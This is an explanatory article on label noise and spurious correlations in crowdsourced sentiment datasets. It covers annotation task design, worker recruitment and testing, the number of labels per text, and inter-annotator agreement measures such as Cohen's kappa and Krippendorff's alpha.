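# Label noise and spurious correlations in crowdsourced sentiment data, and their effects on trained classifiers

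## Sentiment labels, label noise and spurious correlations

Sentiment classification is the task of sorting texts, such as product reviews, blog posts or tweets, by the opinion they express, usually into positive, negative and neutral. The opinion may be general or about a single target, such as a person, a party or a policy. *SemEval-2016 Task 4* (2016) defines the task similarly. Market researchers and political scientists use classifiers, the programs that do the sorting, to summarise more text than anyone could read.

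A classifier learns from labeled texts. In crowdsourced data, the labels come from people recruited and paid through an online platform, and some of those labels are wrong. These errors are called label noise. Even when every label is right, a classifier can be misled by a spurious correlation, in which an irrelevant feature, such as a director's name, happens to appear mostly in positive reviews. The two problems overlap when workers' errors correlate with particular words.

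### From text to predicted label

The steps are easiest to see in bag-of-words logistic regression, an old and simple classifier that *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (2020) uses as its example. The program counts how often each vocabulary word occurs in the text, ignoring word order. It multiplies each count by that word's weight and adds the products to get a score *s*. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), turns the score into an estimated probability that the text is positive. Suppose "lovely" has a weight of 1.5, "broke" a weight of −2, and every other word a weight of 0. The review "Lovely headphones, broke in a week" scores −0.5, which gives a probability of about 0.38, so the classifier outputs "negative".

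The program learns the weights by comparing its outputs with the labels of the training texts and repeatedly adjusting the weights to reduce the mismatch. It has no other information about what sentiment is. Newer classifiers replace the word counts with a neural network, often one already trained on large amounts of unlabelled text, so they can take account of word order and context. Training still fits them to the labels in the same way.

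Researchers test a classifier on texts kept out of training and compare its outputs with the gold labels, the single label per text that the dataset treats as correct. Accuracy is the share of outputs that match. A useless classifier can have high accuracy when one class is common. In the English test set of *SemEval-2017 Task 4* (Rosenthal, Farra and Nakov, 2017), 5,937 of 12,284 tweets are neutral, so a program that labels every tweet neutral is 48% accurate. *SemEval-2017 Task 4* therefore used average recall as its main measure, which is the share of each class's tweets that the classifier finds, averaged over the three classes. The always-neutral program scores one third. Neither measure detects wrong gold labels, and a correct prediction counts as an error when the gold label is wrong. This also applies to a modern language model that classifies from a written instruction and needs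 no sentiment training set, because researchers still have to check its answers against labelled texts.

### Where the labels come from

An annotator is anyone or anything that assigns a label, and sentiment datasets have relied on very different ones. The best-known datasets are these:

| Dataset | Texts | Source of the label | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 50,000 film reviews | The author's own star rating | Positive, negative |
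| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews | The customer's own star rating | One to five stars, often grouped into positive and negative |
| SemEval Twitter | Tweets, mostly about topics in the news | Five or more crowd workers per tweet | Positive, negative, neutral; in some years also a five-point scale |
| GoEmotions | 58,009 Reddit comments | Three or five paid raters per comment | 27 emotions and neutral |

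Crowd workers' labels record how strangers read a text. SemEval is a series of shared evaluations in which many teams test their systems on the same data. For its first Twitter sentiment task, described in *SemEval-2013 Task 2*, Nakov, Kozareva and colleagues (2013) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk three cents for each message. Five workers judged each message, and the organisers used the majority answer as the gold label and threw out ties. Rosenthal and colleagues used another platform, CrowdFlower, and included hidden test questions to catch careless workers.

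GoEmotions is a crowdsourced dataset whose labels are finer than positive or negative sentiment. Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020), in *GoEmotions*, asked 82 native English speakers from India which emotions the writer of a comment was expressing. *Subjective Crowd Disagreements for Subjective Data* (2023) describes these raters as Mechanical Turk workers. They saw neither the author's name nor the forum the comment came from, so their labels are readers' inferences about the writer from a few words. Researchers who want sentiment labels from GoEmotions have to group the emotions, and some, such as surprise, end up as neither positive nor negative.

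Star ratings come from the reviewer, who knows what he or she meant. Maas, Daly and colleagues (*Learning Word Vectors for Sentiment Analysis*, 2011) built the IMDB dataset by counting ratings of four or less out of ten as negative and seven or more as positive, and they left out everything in between. No annotator read the reviews to label them. Amazon's stars work the same way on a five-point scale.

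A rating sums up a whole experience, so it can still be a bad label for the words next to it. The problem is worst when researchers split reviews into sentences, as Wang, Liu and colleagues did with film, laptop and restaurant reviews in *Learning with Noisy Labels for Sentence-level Sentiment Classification* (2019). Each sentence inherited the label of its review, so a complaint about the battery in an otherwise positive review was labelled positive, as was any plain statement of fact in that review.

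**Hashtags and emoticons** also come from the author, but as part of the message. A researcher collects tweets that contain a smiley, treats the smiley as a positive label and trains a classifier to predict that label from the remaining words. This is usually called distant supervision. Each label costs almost nothing, so the datasets can be enormous. Lehmann and co-authors (2017) trained a model on 1,246 million tweets to predict which of 64 common emojis each one contained, then reused the model to detect sentiment, emotion and sarcasm. The labels are noisy because people put a smiley after a complaint to soften it, and a hashtag such as #happy may be a joke. None of the four datasets in the table gets its labels this way.

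These differences matter because researchers often apply results from one kind of label to another. An error in IMDB means that an author's star rating disagrees with the text of the review, so the number of such errors doesn't show how often crowd workers misread tweets. IMDB also lacks lukewarm reviews, which workers would presumably have found hardest to label. Cleaning up IMDB's labels is easier than cleaning up those of SemEval's tweets, so a method that works well on IMDB may do worse on the tweets.

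### Mistakes and ambiguous texts

Whether a sentiment label is correct depends on the question the worker was asked. Rosenthal and colleagues gave their workers an example tweet in which a football fan said that a Saturday without Leeds United did not feel normal. The correct label was weakly negative for the tweet's overall sentiment but highly positive for its sentiment towards Leeds United. A worker who confused the two questions would mislabel the tweet despite understanding it.

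Once the annotation question is fixed, some labels are plain mistakes. A worker who marks "Broke in a week, I want my money back" as positive has slipped or not read the text. Other texts are ambiguous. "Well, they're headphones" might be mild approval, boredom or a flat statement, and careful annotators could defend different labels. More workers, or better ones, will usually outvote a mistake, but they will not resolve an ambiguity, and a dataset with one gold label per text does not show which texts were ambiguous.

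The label set causes some disagreement between workers. Nakov and colleagues originally offered both "objective" (the text conveys no opinion) and "neutral", but merged them after finding that workers tended to confuse the two. This prevented ties on some messages without changing how any worker had read them.

Annotators do not reliably flag ambiguous texts. The GoEmotions raters could tick a box for comments that were particularly hard to label, and they did so for 1.6% of examples. At least two raters agreed on a label for 94% of the comments, but three or more agreed for only 31%. Agreement among three is a demanding standard with 28 options and often just three raters, but the 69% of comments that fell short of it so far exceed the 1.6% flagged that the tick-box cannot serve as a measure of ambiguity.

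The distinction also limits where the theory applies. Wang and colleagues describe sentiment annotation as subjective, but they model each recorded label as a "clean" label that some process may have flipped. Most mathematical work on label noise makes the same assumption. That assumption fits the broken headphones example, but the ambiguous review may not have a single clean label to recover.

### Random, class-conditional and feature-dependent noise

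For texts that do have a correct label, the important thing is which ones are mislabeled. Suppose an invented set of 1,000 headphone reviews contains 500 that are truly positive and 500 that are truly negative. Of the positive reviews, 100 use "sick" as praise ("the bass is sick"), and the word appears nowhere else. Each of the following cases has 80 wrong labels, an error rate of 8%.

*Random noise*, also called uniform or symmetric noise, gives every text the same chance of a wrong label. For example, workers might accidentally click the wrong label on 8% of reviews, regardless of their content.

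*Class-conditional noise* occurs at a rate that depends only on the true class. For example, if the labeling form opens with "negative" already selected and workers skip 16% of the reviews at random, the skipped negative reviews happen to be labeled correctly, while the skipped positive ones are labeled incorrectly.

The rate of *feature-dependent noise* depends on what the text contains. Here the workers are careful, but most do not know the slang, so they mark 80 of the 100 "sick" reviews as negative.

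| Expected wrong labels | 100 positive reviews with "sick" | 400 other positive reviews | 500 negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Class-conditional | 16 | 64 | 0 |
| Feature-dependent | 80 | 0 | 0 |

Let *x* be the text, *y* its correct label and *ỹ* the recorded label. In the general case, called feature-dependent noise, the probability of a recorded label can depend on both the text and the correct label, and is written P(*ỹ* | *x*, *y*). *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) uses this notation but calls the noise "instance-dependent". If the recorded label doesn't depend on the text once the correct label is known, the noise is class-conditional, and a small table of flip rates, with one row per class, describes it completely. If the noise doesn't depend on the class either, a single flip rate is enough.

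Researchers like the simpler patterns because they can create them by flipping labels in a clean dataset at a chosen rate. Human errors seldom follow such simple patterns. *AlleNoise* (2024), a benchmark of texts with real labelling errors, treats realistic noise as feature-dependent. It also reports that established methods for handling wrong labels worked very well on artificial errors added to the same texts but failed on the real ones. The benchmark is not a sentiment dataset, but its result is a good reason to check how the errors in any noise experiment were produced.

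### Spurious correlations and shortcuts

A classifier learns to use any word that correlates with a label. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* describes a simple classifier of film reviews that gave large positive weights to "enjoyable" and "masterpiece", but also to "animated" and "spielberg". The paper calls a correlation genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect the word to help determine the label. Adding "enjoyable" to a sentence changes its sentiment, whereas a director's name only identifies who made the film, so its association with positive labels is spurious.

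This tests whether the word matters, and a word can matter without being positive or negative by itself. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) contrasts two such neutral words, "Titanic" and "not". A classifier could ignore "Titanic" and lose nothing, but it would do worse if it ignored "not", because the sentiment of "not good" depends on that word.

A shortcut is a classifier's decision rule that relies on a spurious correlation in the data. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) also distinguishes the two in this way, and it traces spurious correlations to two origins. Some exist in the world, as when a director really does make popular films, and others come from the data collection process.

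Film reviews can contain spurious correlations even when every label is correct. Maas and colleagues found that 1,299 of the 2,000 reviews in an older benchmark shared their film with at least one other review. Of the 406 films with more than one review, 249 had reviews that all carried the same label. When researchers split the collection at random, about half of the test reviews matched a training review in both film and label, so a classifier could do well by memorising characters' names. For IMDB, Maas and colleagues therefore put different films in the training and test sets, so that memorising a particular film would not help. A director's name can still help, because the same director may have films in both sets.

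### When errors follow a feature

The headphone reviews show how label noise can create a spurious correlation. Of the 100 "sick" reviews, 92 still carry a positive label under random noise, and 84 do under class-conditional noise. In both cases the classifier still learns that "sick" is praise, but less strongly than it should, and class-conditional noise also biases it towards "negative" overall. Under feature-dependent noise, only 20 of the 100 labels are positive, so the classifier learns the workers' mistaken reading of "sick" as a complaint, even though the overall error rate is 8% in all three cases.

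Theory supports the view that random noise does little harm. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, explains that if every label has the same chance of flipping, and that chance is below one half, the better of two decision rules still agrees more often, on average, with the noisy labels, so enough data will reveal which rule is better. The argument can still hold if the chance of flipping varies somewhat from text to text, but it does not apply to the slang reviews, because most of their labels are wrong.

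Collecting more data does not fix this kind of error, because the new reviews are misread in the same way. *Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning* (2020) demonstrated the effect on small pictures of clothing with artificial label errors. Larger training sets kept raising accuracy under random and class-conditional noise, but under feature-dependent noise, accuracy stopped improving after the first tenth of the data. The networks also scored well on held-back pictures with the same kind of errors and poorly on clean ones. The study used pictures rather than reviews, and its networks were small by present standards, but the same problem arises when one group of workers labels both the training and the test texts. A classifier that has learned to treat "sick" as a complaint will mostly be marked correct for doing so.

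Such errors are harder to find in real data, because a word can correlate with a label for legitimate reasons. *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers* (2023) looked for them in CivilComments, a collection of online comments labeled for toxicity, by estimating how much a word shifts the label after accounting for the rest of the comment. As expected, the estimate was close to zero for "guys" and high for "racist". It was also high for "gay" and "black", words that should not make a comment toxic, which the paper interprets as a possible sign of annotator bias. Another possibility is that the method did not fully account for the hostile language that appears alongside those words in online comments. Only re-examining the comments could distinguish between the two explanations.

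## Writing the labelling task and choosing the workers

Whether workers misread "sick" in a headphone review depends on who they are and on what the researchers decided before labelling began. The researchers choose what to ask, which answers to offer, how much of the surrounding conversation to show, whom to recruit and test, and how many people should label each text. A bad choice can put the same error into thousands of labels.

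### Whose sentiment to ask about

The usual instruction is to label a text as positive, negative or neutral. Mohammad (2016), in *A Practical Guide to Sentiment Annotation*, argues that this works for simple texts but leaves workers unsure how to label many others. In an invented example, a reviewer writes, "So happy I finally returned these awful headphones." The reviewer is happy but dislikes the headphones, so a careful worker could defend either "positive" or "negative". Mohammad lists other difficult cases, including sports results (good news for one side only), bad news reported without emotion, rhetorical questions and retweets of someone else's opinion.

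His first remedy is to ask a single, more exact question, "What kind of language is the speaker using?" Workers can answer that the language is positive, negative, sarcastic or mocking, partly positive and partly negative, or neither. The word "language" is meant to stop a German football fan from marking "Yay! France beat Germany 3–1" as negative. The instructions also ask workers to ignore whether they agree with the speaker, so "Evolution makes no sense" counts as negative language, and to pick the answer that most people would give. Asking for the most common answer probably raises agreement between workers, but it also discourages them from reporting unusual readings, which makes ambiguous texts harder to spot.

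The other remedy is to ask workers four questions: what the speaker's emotional state is, what the main target of the opinion is, what the speaker's attitude towards that target is, and how most people regard it. For the headphone review, the first three answers would be a positive state, the headphones, and a negative attitude. Mohammad warns that crowd workers may confuse the questions about state, attitude and general opinion, and advises training them on a small set first. He did not test either questionnaire against the usual instruction, so the examples are the only support for both.

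There is better evidence that the choice of question matters. In *Data Quality from Crowdsourcing*, Hsueh, Melville and Sindhwani (2009) studied passages from political blogs that mentioned either Barack Obama or John McCain during the 2008 US election. Three expert annotators labelled the surface sentiment of 36 passages and, separately, whether the writer meant to support or oppose the candidate. The two labels matched in only 42.5% of cases. Bloggers often backed a candidate by attacking his opponent, and many were cynical. The sample is tiny, but with so much disagreement, a classifier trained on surface sentiment would poorly predict whom political bloggers support.

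Researchers also have to choose between what the writer felt, which star ratings record, and what a reader finds in the text, which crowd labels record. In *The Rating Game*, Borgholt, Simonsen and Hovy (2015) measured the difference between the two on IMDB reviews whose writers had given ratings out of ten. They discarded reviews that mentioned the rating, then had five CrowdFlower workers rate each remaining review on the same scale. Three trained annotators, including two of the study's authors, rated a subset of 317 reviews.

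The average of the five workers' ratings differed from the author's rating by 0.96 points, as did the average of the trained annotators' ratings. About 80% of these averages were within one point of the author's rating, and slightly more than 5% were over two points off. Individual workers were less accurate. Their ratings typically differed from the author's by 1.15 points, and a few put a review at the opposite end of the scale. The workers and trained annotators were closer to each other (0.71 points) than either group was to the authors. Readers evidently share an impression of a review that differs slightly from the author's rating.

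Borgholt and colleagues then trained a simple word-count model on each kind of rating. The average error was 1.66 points for the model trained and tested on authors' ratings, and 1.31 for the one trained and tested on the crowd's. Some of that gap arises because the crowd avoided extreme ratings, which makes large errors less likely. After the researchers matched the two sets so that each rating was equally common in both, the errors were 1.52 and 1.34. The model trained on crowd ratings also predicted authors' ratings slightly better than the model trained on them, with an average error of 1.60 against 1.66.

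The study takes this as a sign that readers' ratings fit the text better. Another possible explanation is that each crowd rating was an average over five people, while each author's rating came from one, and averages are less erratic. The study did not train a model on single workers' ratings, which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

The gap between writers and readers is much wider for finer categories. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, had 123 American social media users label 729 of their own posts with the GoEmotions categories, then gave the same posts to other crowd workers. On average across the emotions, these readers found fewer than a third of the labels the writers had chosen. A company should therefore be cautious about using strangers' labels to learn how its customers feel, though it needs such labels to learn how its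 own announcements come across.

### Which answers to offer

Workers who can only choose positive, negative or neutral cannot accurately label a text that fits none of these. In *Sentiment Analysis*, Kenyon-Dean, Ahmed and colleagues (2018) at McGill University added a fourth option. They collected 7,026 English tweets about sports, food, media and consumer technology, plus a small general sample, and excluded tweets with links or images. On CrowdFlower, 181 workers supplied five labels per tweet. Workers first decided whether a tweet expressed any sentiment. If it did not, they marked it OBJECTIVE; otherwise, they chose POSITIVE, NEGATIVE or COMPLICATED. The instructions recommended COMPLICATED for sentiment that was ambiguous, mixed or open to both readings.

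| Largest number of workers choosing the same label | Tweets | Share of tweets | Classifier's macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 2,415 | 34.4% | 0.803 |
| Four | 2,090 | 29.7% | 0.680 |
| Three | 1,968 | 28.0% | 0.533 |
| Two or fewer | 553 | 7.9% | Left out |

COMPLICATED was the majority label for only 62 tweets. At least four workers chose it for 13 tweets, and all five chose it for just one, whose writer found an iPhone "so big and hard to use" but liked it anyway. Nearly all of the 13 combined praise and complaint like this, which a single reader can see. Ambiguity is much harder for one reader to notice, because a worker who reads a tweet as a complaint has no particular reason to suspect that the next worker will read it as affectionate. No worker chose COMPLICATED for the tweet "i am really missing the food my family makes rn", which received two positive labels, two negative and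 one objective.

The test questions probably also discouraged workers from choosing COMPLICATED. Kenyon-Dean and colleagues tried some test questions whose correct answer was COMPLICATED, but dropped them after good workers protested. That was reasonable, since it's odd to demand agreement about texts that people disagree on. But every remaining test question had one of the other three answers, so a worker who chose COMPLICATED on a hidden test question always lost a mark.

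Some of the disagreement may also come from the question, because workers had to choose a single label for the whole tweet. Mohammad's four questions would let them say both that the writer who misses the family's cooking is sad and that the writer likes the food.

The last column of the table comes from a logistic regression classifier. F1 for a class is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *R* is the classifier's recall for that class and *P* is its precision, the share of its outputs for that class that are right. Macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over the classes, so the common OBJECTIVE class does not dominate it. The team set aside the disputed tweets and those with a COMPLICATED majority, trained the classifier on the rest, and tested it on held-out tweets at each level of agreement.

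The scores fall steeply as agreement falls, and Kenyon-Dean and colleagues conclude that disagreement is not simply human error and that the low-agreement tweets are a different kind of text. The scores alone can't establish this, because careless workers would also produce the pattern in the table. A three-to-two vote among careless workers would give a wrong gold label more often than a five-to-nothing vote, and the classifier would score lower for disagreeing with wrong labels. Examples like the one about family cooking suggest that difficult tweets explain a good part of the drop, but how large a part is unclear.

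Researchers often throw disputed texts away. STS-Gold, an earlier Twitter dataset, leaves out 794 of 3,000 annotated tweets because the three annotators did not all agree. A classifier in use will still encounter such tweets, so a test set without them overstates its performance. The McGill team kept its disputed tweets and published every worker's answer. The team also tried treating the 615 disputed and COMPLICATED tweets as a separate class, but the classifier's F1 for that class was only 0.163.

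Adding many more answer options can slow workers down and lower their agreement. Niu, El-Tawil and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Emotion Annotations in the Era of Large Language Models*, gave separate groups of 29 workers the same GoEmotions comments with either 11 or 30 emotions to choose from. Workers with 11 options felt restricted on 33.5% of comments, against 11.6% for those with 30, but the longer list took 25 seconds per comment instead of 18. The average overlap between two workers' choices, where 1 means identical choices, was also lower with the longer list, at 0.20 against 0.29. Some of that drop occurs simply because a longer list gives people more ways to differ.

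Demszky and colleagues chose GoEmotions' 27 emotions after two pilot rounds, of 3,000 and 2,000 comments, in which raters could suggest emotions missing from the list. The team added six, including disappointment and relief, and removed five, including boredom and calmness, that raters had seldom chosen or had disagreed about. They acknowledge that these changes partly explain the agreement in the final data. Comments expressing boredom are presumably still in the dataset under other labels.

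Datasets can use the same category name for different things. Öhman and Koufakou (2026), in *Fear Is Not Always Fear*, trained one network on several emotion datasets, with a separate set of outputs for each, and ran it on the same 2,765 social media texts. The outputs trained on the BRIGHTER dataset marked 70.8% of the texts as fearful, and those trained on GoEmotions marked 7.6%. Both ranked the texts in nearly the same order, and across the study's comparisons about half of such gaps came from how common each label was in the training data. Counting GoEmotions' separate "nervousness" category as fear barely narrowed the gap, so the placement of milder cases in that category explains little of it. For surprise, outputs trained on different datasets often ranked the texts differently. The datasets contain different kinds of text as well as different instructions, so the study cannot isolate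 the effect of the labelling. The results are still a good reason to compare two datasets on shared texts before merging them.

### How much context to show

GoEmotions raters saw only the comment, which was 3 to 30 words and punctuation marks long, and not the post it replied to. Demszky and colleagues gave them definitions and examples of the emotions and told them to choose only those they were reasonably confident about. Raters who were not certain of any emotion were to choose "neutral", so that label can cover both comments without emotion and comments the rater did not understand. Raters could also tick a box to mark a comment as difficult, which could have separated the two groups, but they seldom did. Three raters labelled each comment, and two more joined if the first three had no label in common. To train their own classifier, the team dropped any label that only one rater had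 chosen, which left 93% of the comments with at least one label.

Surge AI, a company that sells annotation, later audited the dataset by asking its own workers whether the existing emotion labels on 1,000 random comments were reasonably accurate. They found strong errors in 308. The published examples include "hell yeah my brother" labelled as annoyance and "Yay, cold McDonald's. My favorite." labelled as love. The company blames the missing context and the raters' unfamiliarity with American slang and politics. One of its examples, "his traps hide the fucking sun", is hard to understand without knowing that it came from a bodybuilding forum, where "traps" are muscles.

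Many of the example labels are plainly wrong, and some would turn a positive comment into a negative one. The 30.8% figure calls for more caution. Surge AI had an interest in a high number, and the post that reports it also advertises the company's relabelled version. Its reviewers judged existing labels instead of labelling the comments afresh. People tend to find errors when told to look for them and to accept a plausible answer when shown one, so this could push the figure either way. Surge AI does not say how many reviewers judged each comment or how often they agreed, so some rejections may only reflect a disagreement between one reviewer and the original labeller. A label can also have the wrong emotion but the right sentiment. For example, a comment labelled "anger" that should have been labelled "annoyance" is still negative.

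Niu and colleagues provide a partial check. They showed native speakers of American English in the United States two sets of labels for each text, one from the dataset and one from the language model GPT-4, without saying which was which. For GoEmotions comments, the evaluators put the dataset's labels on the inaccurate side of a seven-point scale in 25.2% of ratings. This figure does not describe the whole dataset, because the researchers deliberately picked more comments with rare emotions and dropped those where GPT-4's labels exactly matched the dataset's. The evaluators preferred GPT-4's labels overall but still put them on the inaccurate side in 14.1% of ratings, so almost any labels might have drawn a fair number of rejections. American readers would probably reject a substantial minority of GoEmotions labels, but neither study shows what share of the labels is wrong.

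Some of these labels may not be raters' errors. Surge AI counts the label "neutral" as a mistake for "But muh narrative! Orange man caused this!!!!!" But the instructions told raters to choose "neutral" if they were not certain of any emotion, and a rater who did not recognise "Orange man" as a mocking nickname for Donald Trump could not be certain. More context might have helped such a rater more than extra care.

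Giving workers context doesn't always help, though. If the classifier will receive only the comment, a label that depends on the forum or the parent post relies on information the classifier won't have. The safest rule is to show workers the same input the classifier will receive, unless the aim is to measure how much the classifier loses without the context.

### Whom to recruit

Most of the comments whose labels Surge AI disputes depend on American usage, and the GoEmotions raters were from India. Demszky and colleagues cite a study that found Indian and American English speakers judge emotions in largely the same way, but it tested tone of voice, so it has little bearing on Reddit slang. If the raters regularly took swearing as a sign of anger, the label noise would be feature-dependent, as in the "sick" example, and a classifier would learn that swearing is negative. "Fucking" is among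 the words most strongly associated with anger and annoyance in GoEmotions, but that could just as well be because annoyed people swear, and Surge AI does not count the errors it reports by type.

Using few raters adds to the risk, because one rater's misunderstanding of a word could recur many times. The 82 GoEmotions raters labelled an average of more than 2,100 comments each. Workers on the McGill tweets averaged about 200 labels each and could label at most 400 tweets.

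Ding, You and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Annotator Demographics on Sentiment Dataset Labeling*, tested whether workers' age and gender affect their sentiment ratings. Through Prolific, a platform that records workers' demographics, they recruited about 1,000 people in the United States to rate 500 short video clips of people giving opinions, from −3 (highly negative) to +3 (highly positive). Workers judged either the whole clip or only its text, sound or picture. Ratings rose by 0.0045 points per year of the worker's age, so two workers forty years apart would differ by about 0.18 points. Gender made a difference of 0.066 points. Both effects were statistically significant but very small, and there was no clear sign that they differed between text and the other formats.

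Researchers in the same study found a larger difference when they compared two extreme mixes of workers. They sorted workers into 16 groups by age and gender, then had a program search for the mix of groups whose ratings came closest to the clips' original labels and the mix whose ratings came least close. One sentiment classifier was 77.8% accurate against the first mix and 72.9% accurate against the second. Against a mix weighted to match the US population, it was 77.0% accurate. Even the gap between the extremes may exaggerate the effect of demographics, because each clip had only about 15 raters to fill 16 groups. A mix that gives heavy weight to a small group may depend on one or two people's answers for a given clip, which would make its labels erratic regardless of demographics.

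Other studies also have mixed results. *Analyzing the Effects of Annotator Gender Across NLP Tasks* found largely no significant differences between men's and women's labels in the tasks it examined. In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens found that annotators' backgrounds played a significant role. Their 1,484 annotators were representative of the US population by sex, age and race, but their tasks, which included rating politeness and offensiveness, did not include sentiment. In the study of authors' own emotion labels, Li and colleagues compared workers who shared the author's age group, gender and race with workers who differed on at least two of these. The first group matched the authors' labels slightly better, with an average F1 of 0.32 against 0.28.

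Age and gender seem to have only a minor influence on ordinary sentiment labels, and knowing the slang and references in the texts probably matters more. None of these studies tested this directly by having Indian and American workers label the same Reddit comments from scratch.

Hiring experts can make a much bigger difference. Hsueh and colleagues compared their three experts with 25 Mechanical Turk workers on the political blog passages. The experts agreed 94.9% of the time on whether a passage was positive or negative, and the workers 61.9%. The experts also spent about two minutes on each passage, while the workers spent 40 seconds, which is about what one should expect at four cents per label. Some of the gap in agreement may therefore reflect time spent rather than expertise.

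### How to test workers

Platforms let researchers admit only workers with a good record, but this is weak protection against noisy labels. Hsueh and colleagues required an approval rate above 95% for their comparison with the experts and still got the low agreement described above. They also found that the noisiest fifth of their workers disagreed with the majority label 70% of the time. Niu and colleagues cite a comparison of four crowdsourcing platforms in which roughly half of the participants failed at least one attention check.

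The McGill team's procedure is typical of a more demanding approach. Workers had to answer at least eight of ten test questions correctly before starting, and saw an explanation whenever they got one wrong. Once they started, 10% of the tweets they labelled were hidden test questions, and the team kept labels only from workers who got at least 80% of those right.

Different kinds of test question catch different kinds of careless or unqualified worker. *User Guide for KOTE* (2022) describes two kinds used in building a Korean dataset of 50,000 online comments. One told workers which label to choose, which catches people who aren't reading. The other used a text that contained the name of the correct emotion, which catches people who read without thinking. Neither would catch an attentive worker who doesn't know what "sick" means in a headphone review. To catch that worker, some test questions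 have to contain the slang, idioms and irony that occur in the real texts, with an explanation for workers who fail. Surge AI says it tested its own workers this way.

The way a test is scored can change how people label. Borgholt and colleagues accepted any test answer within two points of the review author's rating, and removed workers who fell below 70%. A worker who thinks a review deserves between 6 and 10 can safely answer 8, which is within two points of every rating in that range. The researchers suggest that this caution explains why the crowd used extreme ratings less than the review authors did. The test also removed workers who often disagreed with the review authors, so an unfiltered crowd's ratings would probably have been further from theirs.

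With a small team, discussion can replace much of the testing. For *A German Gold-Standard Dataset for Sentiment Analysis in Software Engineering* (2025), raters practised on 20 statements and cleared up their questions before starting. They later met to compare labels and then revised their first 100 labels. Discussion catches misunderstandings of the task that a test with fixed answers would only mark as wrong. It also teaches raters to settle doubtful cases in the same way, so their later agreement is weaker evidence of how an outsider would read the text. It doesn't scale well either. The dataset has 6,000 statements, and each rater had four weeks.

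### How many people should label each text

A budget of 1,000 labels can cover 1,000 texts once or 200 texts five times. Brew, Greene and Cunningham, in *The Interaction Between Supervised Learning and Crowdsourcing*, compared such choices using non-experts' positive or negative labels for economic news articles. They took the first label for each article, collected labels until two agreed, or collected labels until three agreed.

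For a given number of articles, the classifier was more accurate when each article had more than one label. But for a given total number of labels, one label per article worked best, because the classifier was trained on more articles. When the researchers flipped some of the labels at random, it worked best instead to collect labels for each article until three agreed.

The original annotators' unusual consistency explains much of this. When Brew and colleagues took articles with more than ten labels and split the labels into two random halves, the two halves had the same majority label 95% of the time. They also tested budgets of only up to about 140 labels, so the experiment doesn't show how best to use 50,000. It does suggest running a small pilot with several labels per text, and buying single labels for the training set only if workers mostly agree.

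In the blog study, Hsueh and colleagues found that one expert's choice between positive and negative matched the experts' majority label 97.4% of the time, while one Mechanical Turk worker's choice matched the workers' majority only 71.4% of the time. Both figures somewhat overstate agreement because each person's own vote counted towards the majority. One expert label may be enough for this choice, but one crowd label is clearly not enough for a difficult political text.

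With single labels, researchers also can't tell which texts people would have disagreed about. Kenyon-Dean and colleagues recommend at least five labels for short texts, because three are too few to separate near-agreement from a narrow majority. One compromise is to buy five or more labels for every test text and for a random sample of the training texts, and one label for each of the rest. The money is best spent on the test set, because errors there affect the score of every classifier tested on it.

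Researchers can also buy extra labels only where the first few disagree, as the GoEmotions team did. This saves money but makes agreement look better than it was. At least two raters agreed on 94% of GoEmotions comments, but that figure includes comments on which the first three raters had no label in common and a match appeared only after two more raters were added.

Extra labels help most when workers make different mistakes. If none of five workers knows that "sick" can be praise, all five will probably make the same mistake, and their agreement will make the wrong label look especially reliable.

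## Measuring disagreement and separating mistakes from ambiguity

Researchers usually judge whether a dataset's labels are reliable by how much the workers agree, and they normally summarise that agreement in one number for the whole dataset. This number cannot distinguish careless answers from different readings of an ambiguous text. Telling them apart takes further labelling.

### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

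Suppose two workers label the same ten tweets. They agree that six are positive and two are negative, and they disagree about the other two. Raw agreement, the share of tweets on which their labels match, is 0.80.

Some of those matches could be luck. Two people who ignored the tweets and marked 70% positive and 30% negative at random would still match 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Cohen's kappa, a measure for two annotators, corrects for this:

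κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Here *P*ₒ is the raw agreement and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator used each label. If one annotator chose "positive" and the other "negative" on both disputed items, and each chose "positive" on one of them, *P*ₑ is 0.58 and kappa is 0.52.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

The observed disagreement, *D*ₒ, is 0.20. The expected disagreement, *D*ₑ, is the probability that two labels drawn without replacement from all 20 (14 positive and 6 negative) differ. This is 2 × (14/20) × (6/19), or 0.44, so alpha is about 0.55. When two annotators label every item, alpha is close to Cohen's kappa but not identical, because alpha pools their labels and corrects for small samples. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a survey of agreement measures, describes the two measures as equivalent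 in this case.

Krippendorff's alpha suits crowdsourcing because it works with any number of annotators and with missing labels, and crowd workers rarely all label the same texts. Fleiss' kappa also works with more than two annotators, but it requires the same number of labels for every text.

The calculation above uses the nominal version of alpha, which treats all disagreements alike. The interval version assigns negative, neutral and positive the values −1, 0 and 1 and squares the difference between two labels, so a disagreement between positive and negative counts four times as much as one between positive and neutral.

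| The two disputed tweets | Nominal alpha | Interval alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Positive against negative | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Positive against neutral | 0.59 | 0.85 |

In the first row nobody used "neutral", so the factor of four applies to both observed and expected disagreement and cancels out. In the second row the observed disagreement is still 0.20, but the expected disagreement rises to 1.37 because random pairs would often combine a positive label with a negative one. The workers therefore disagreed much less than they would have by chance.

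Correcting for chance can give a low agreement score when one class is rare, even if workers agree on most items. If two workers agree that nine tweets are positive and split over the tenth, positive against negative, raw agreement is 0.90 and alpha is 0. The workers have given no evidence that they can recognise a negative tweet, but the other nine labels may all be right. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) reports a real case, in which three annotators sorted benchmark items into two classes. Pairs of annotators agreed 89% of the time on average, yet Fleiss' kappa was 0.25. Gwet's AC1, whose estimate of chance agreement is less sensitive to rare classes, was 0.88. Publishing raw agreement and the class counts next to alpha lets readers spot such cases.

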